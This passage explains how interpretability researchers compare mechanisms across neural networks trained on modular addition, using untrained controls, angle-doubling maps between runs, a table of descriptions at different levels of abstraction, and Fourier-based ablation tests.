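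An untrained control is useful only if the map can extract information about as easily from the untrained network as from the trained one. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters were harder to align than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training their activations concentrate in a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract. A trained network could therefore score below its control even if it used the algorithm.

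For runs A and B, the type of map we choose also determines what counts as the same mechanism. No linear map relates their circles, but a simple non-linear map that doubles every angle turns run A's circle into run B's. Deciding whether to allow that map therefore means deciding whether frequency is part of the mechanism or an incidental detail.

### What a coarser description can predict

The two runs match under some descriptions and not under others.

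| Description | Where it holds | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Particular neurons carry frequency 2 | Run B | The effect of removing those neurons |
| The network uses frequency 2 | Every run with that frequency | Which directions matter, and which wrong answers score highest |
| The network adds angles on circles | Runs A and B, and other clocks | Circular embeddings of unknown frequency |
| The network combines approximate cosets | Clocks and pizzas | Roughly how many frequencies the network needs |
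| The network adds with a modulus of 7 | Every accurate run | Only the outputs |

A description further down the table is more likely to hold in a new run, but it predicts less about that run's components. A researcher who knows only that a network combines approximate cosets cannot tell which neuron to ablate or how much the loss will rise.

A researcher can recover some of these predictions by measuring the details that the description doesn't specify. For modular addition, a Fourier transform of the new run's embeddings shows which frequencies it uses. The researcher can then predict that removing the activity for those frequencies will ruin the network's performance, while removing everything else will not. Chughtai and colleagues ran the equivalent test for all seven groups, identifying each network's own representations before removing them. The average loss rose from below 0.05 to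 at least 5.9 for every group and design.

This works because mathematicians can list every representation that a network could learn for a given group. Researchers have no such list for language tasks. The closest equivalent so far is the two-head template for the Stanford GPT-2 models, which is based on a search of every model.
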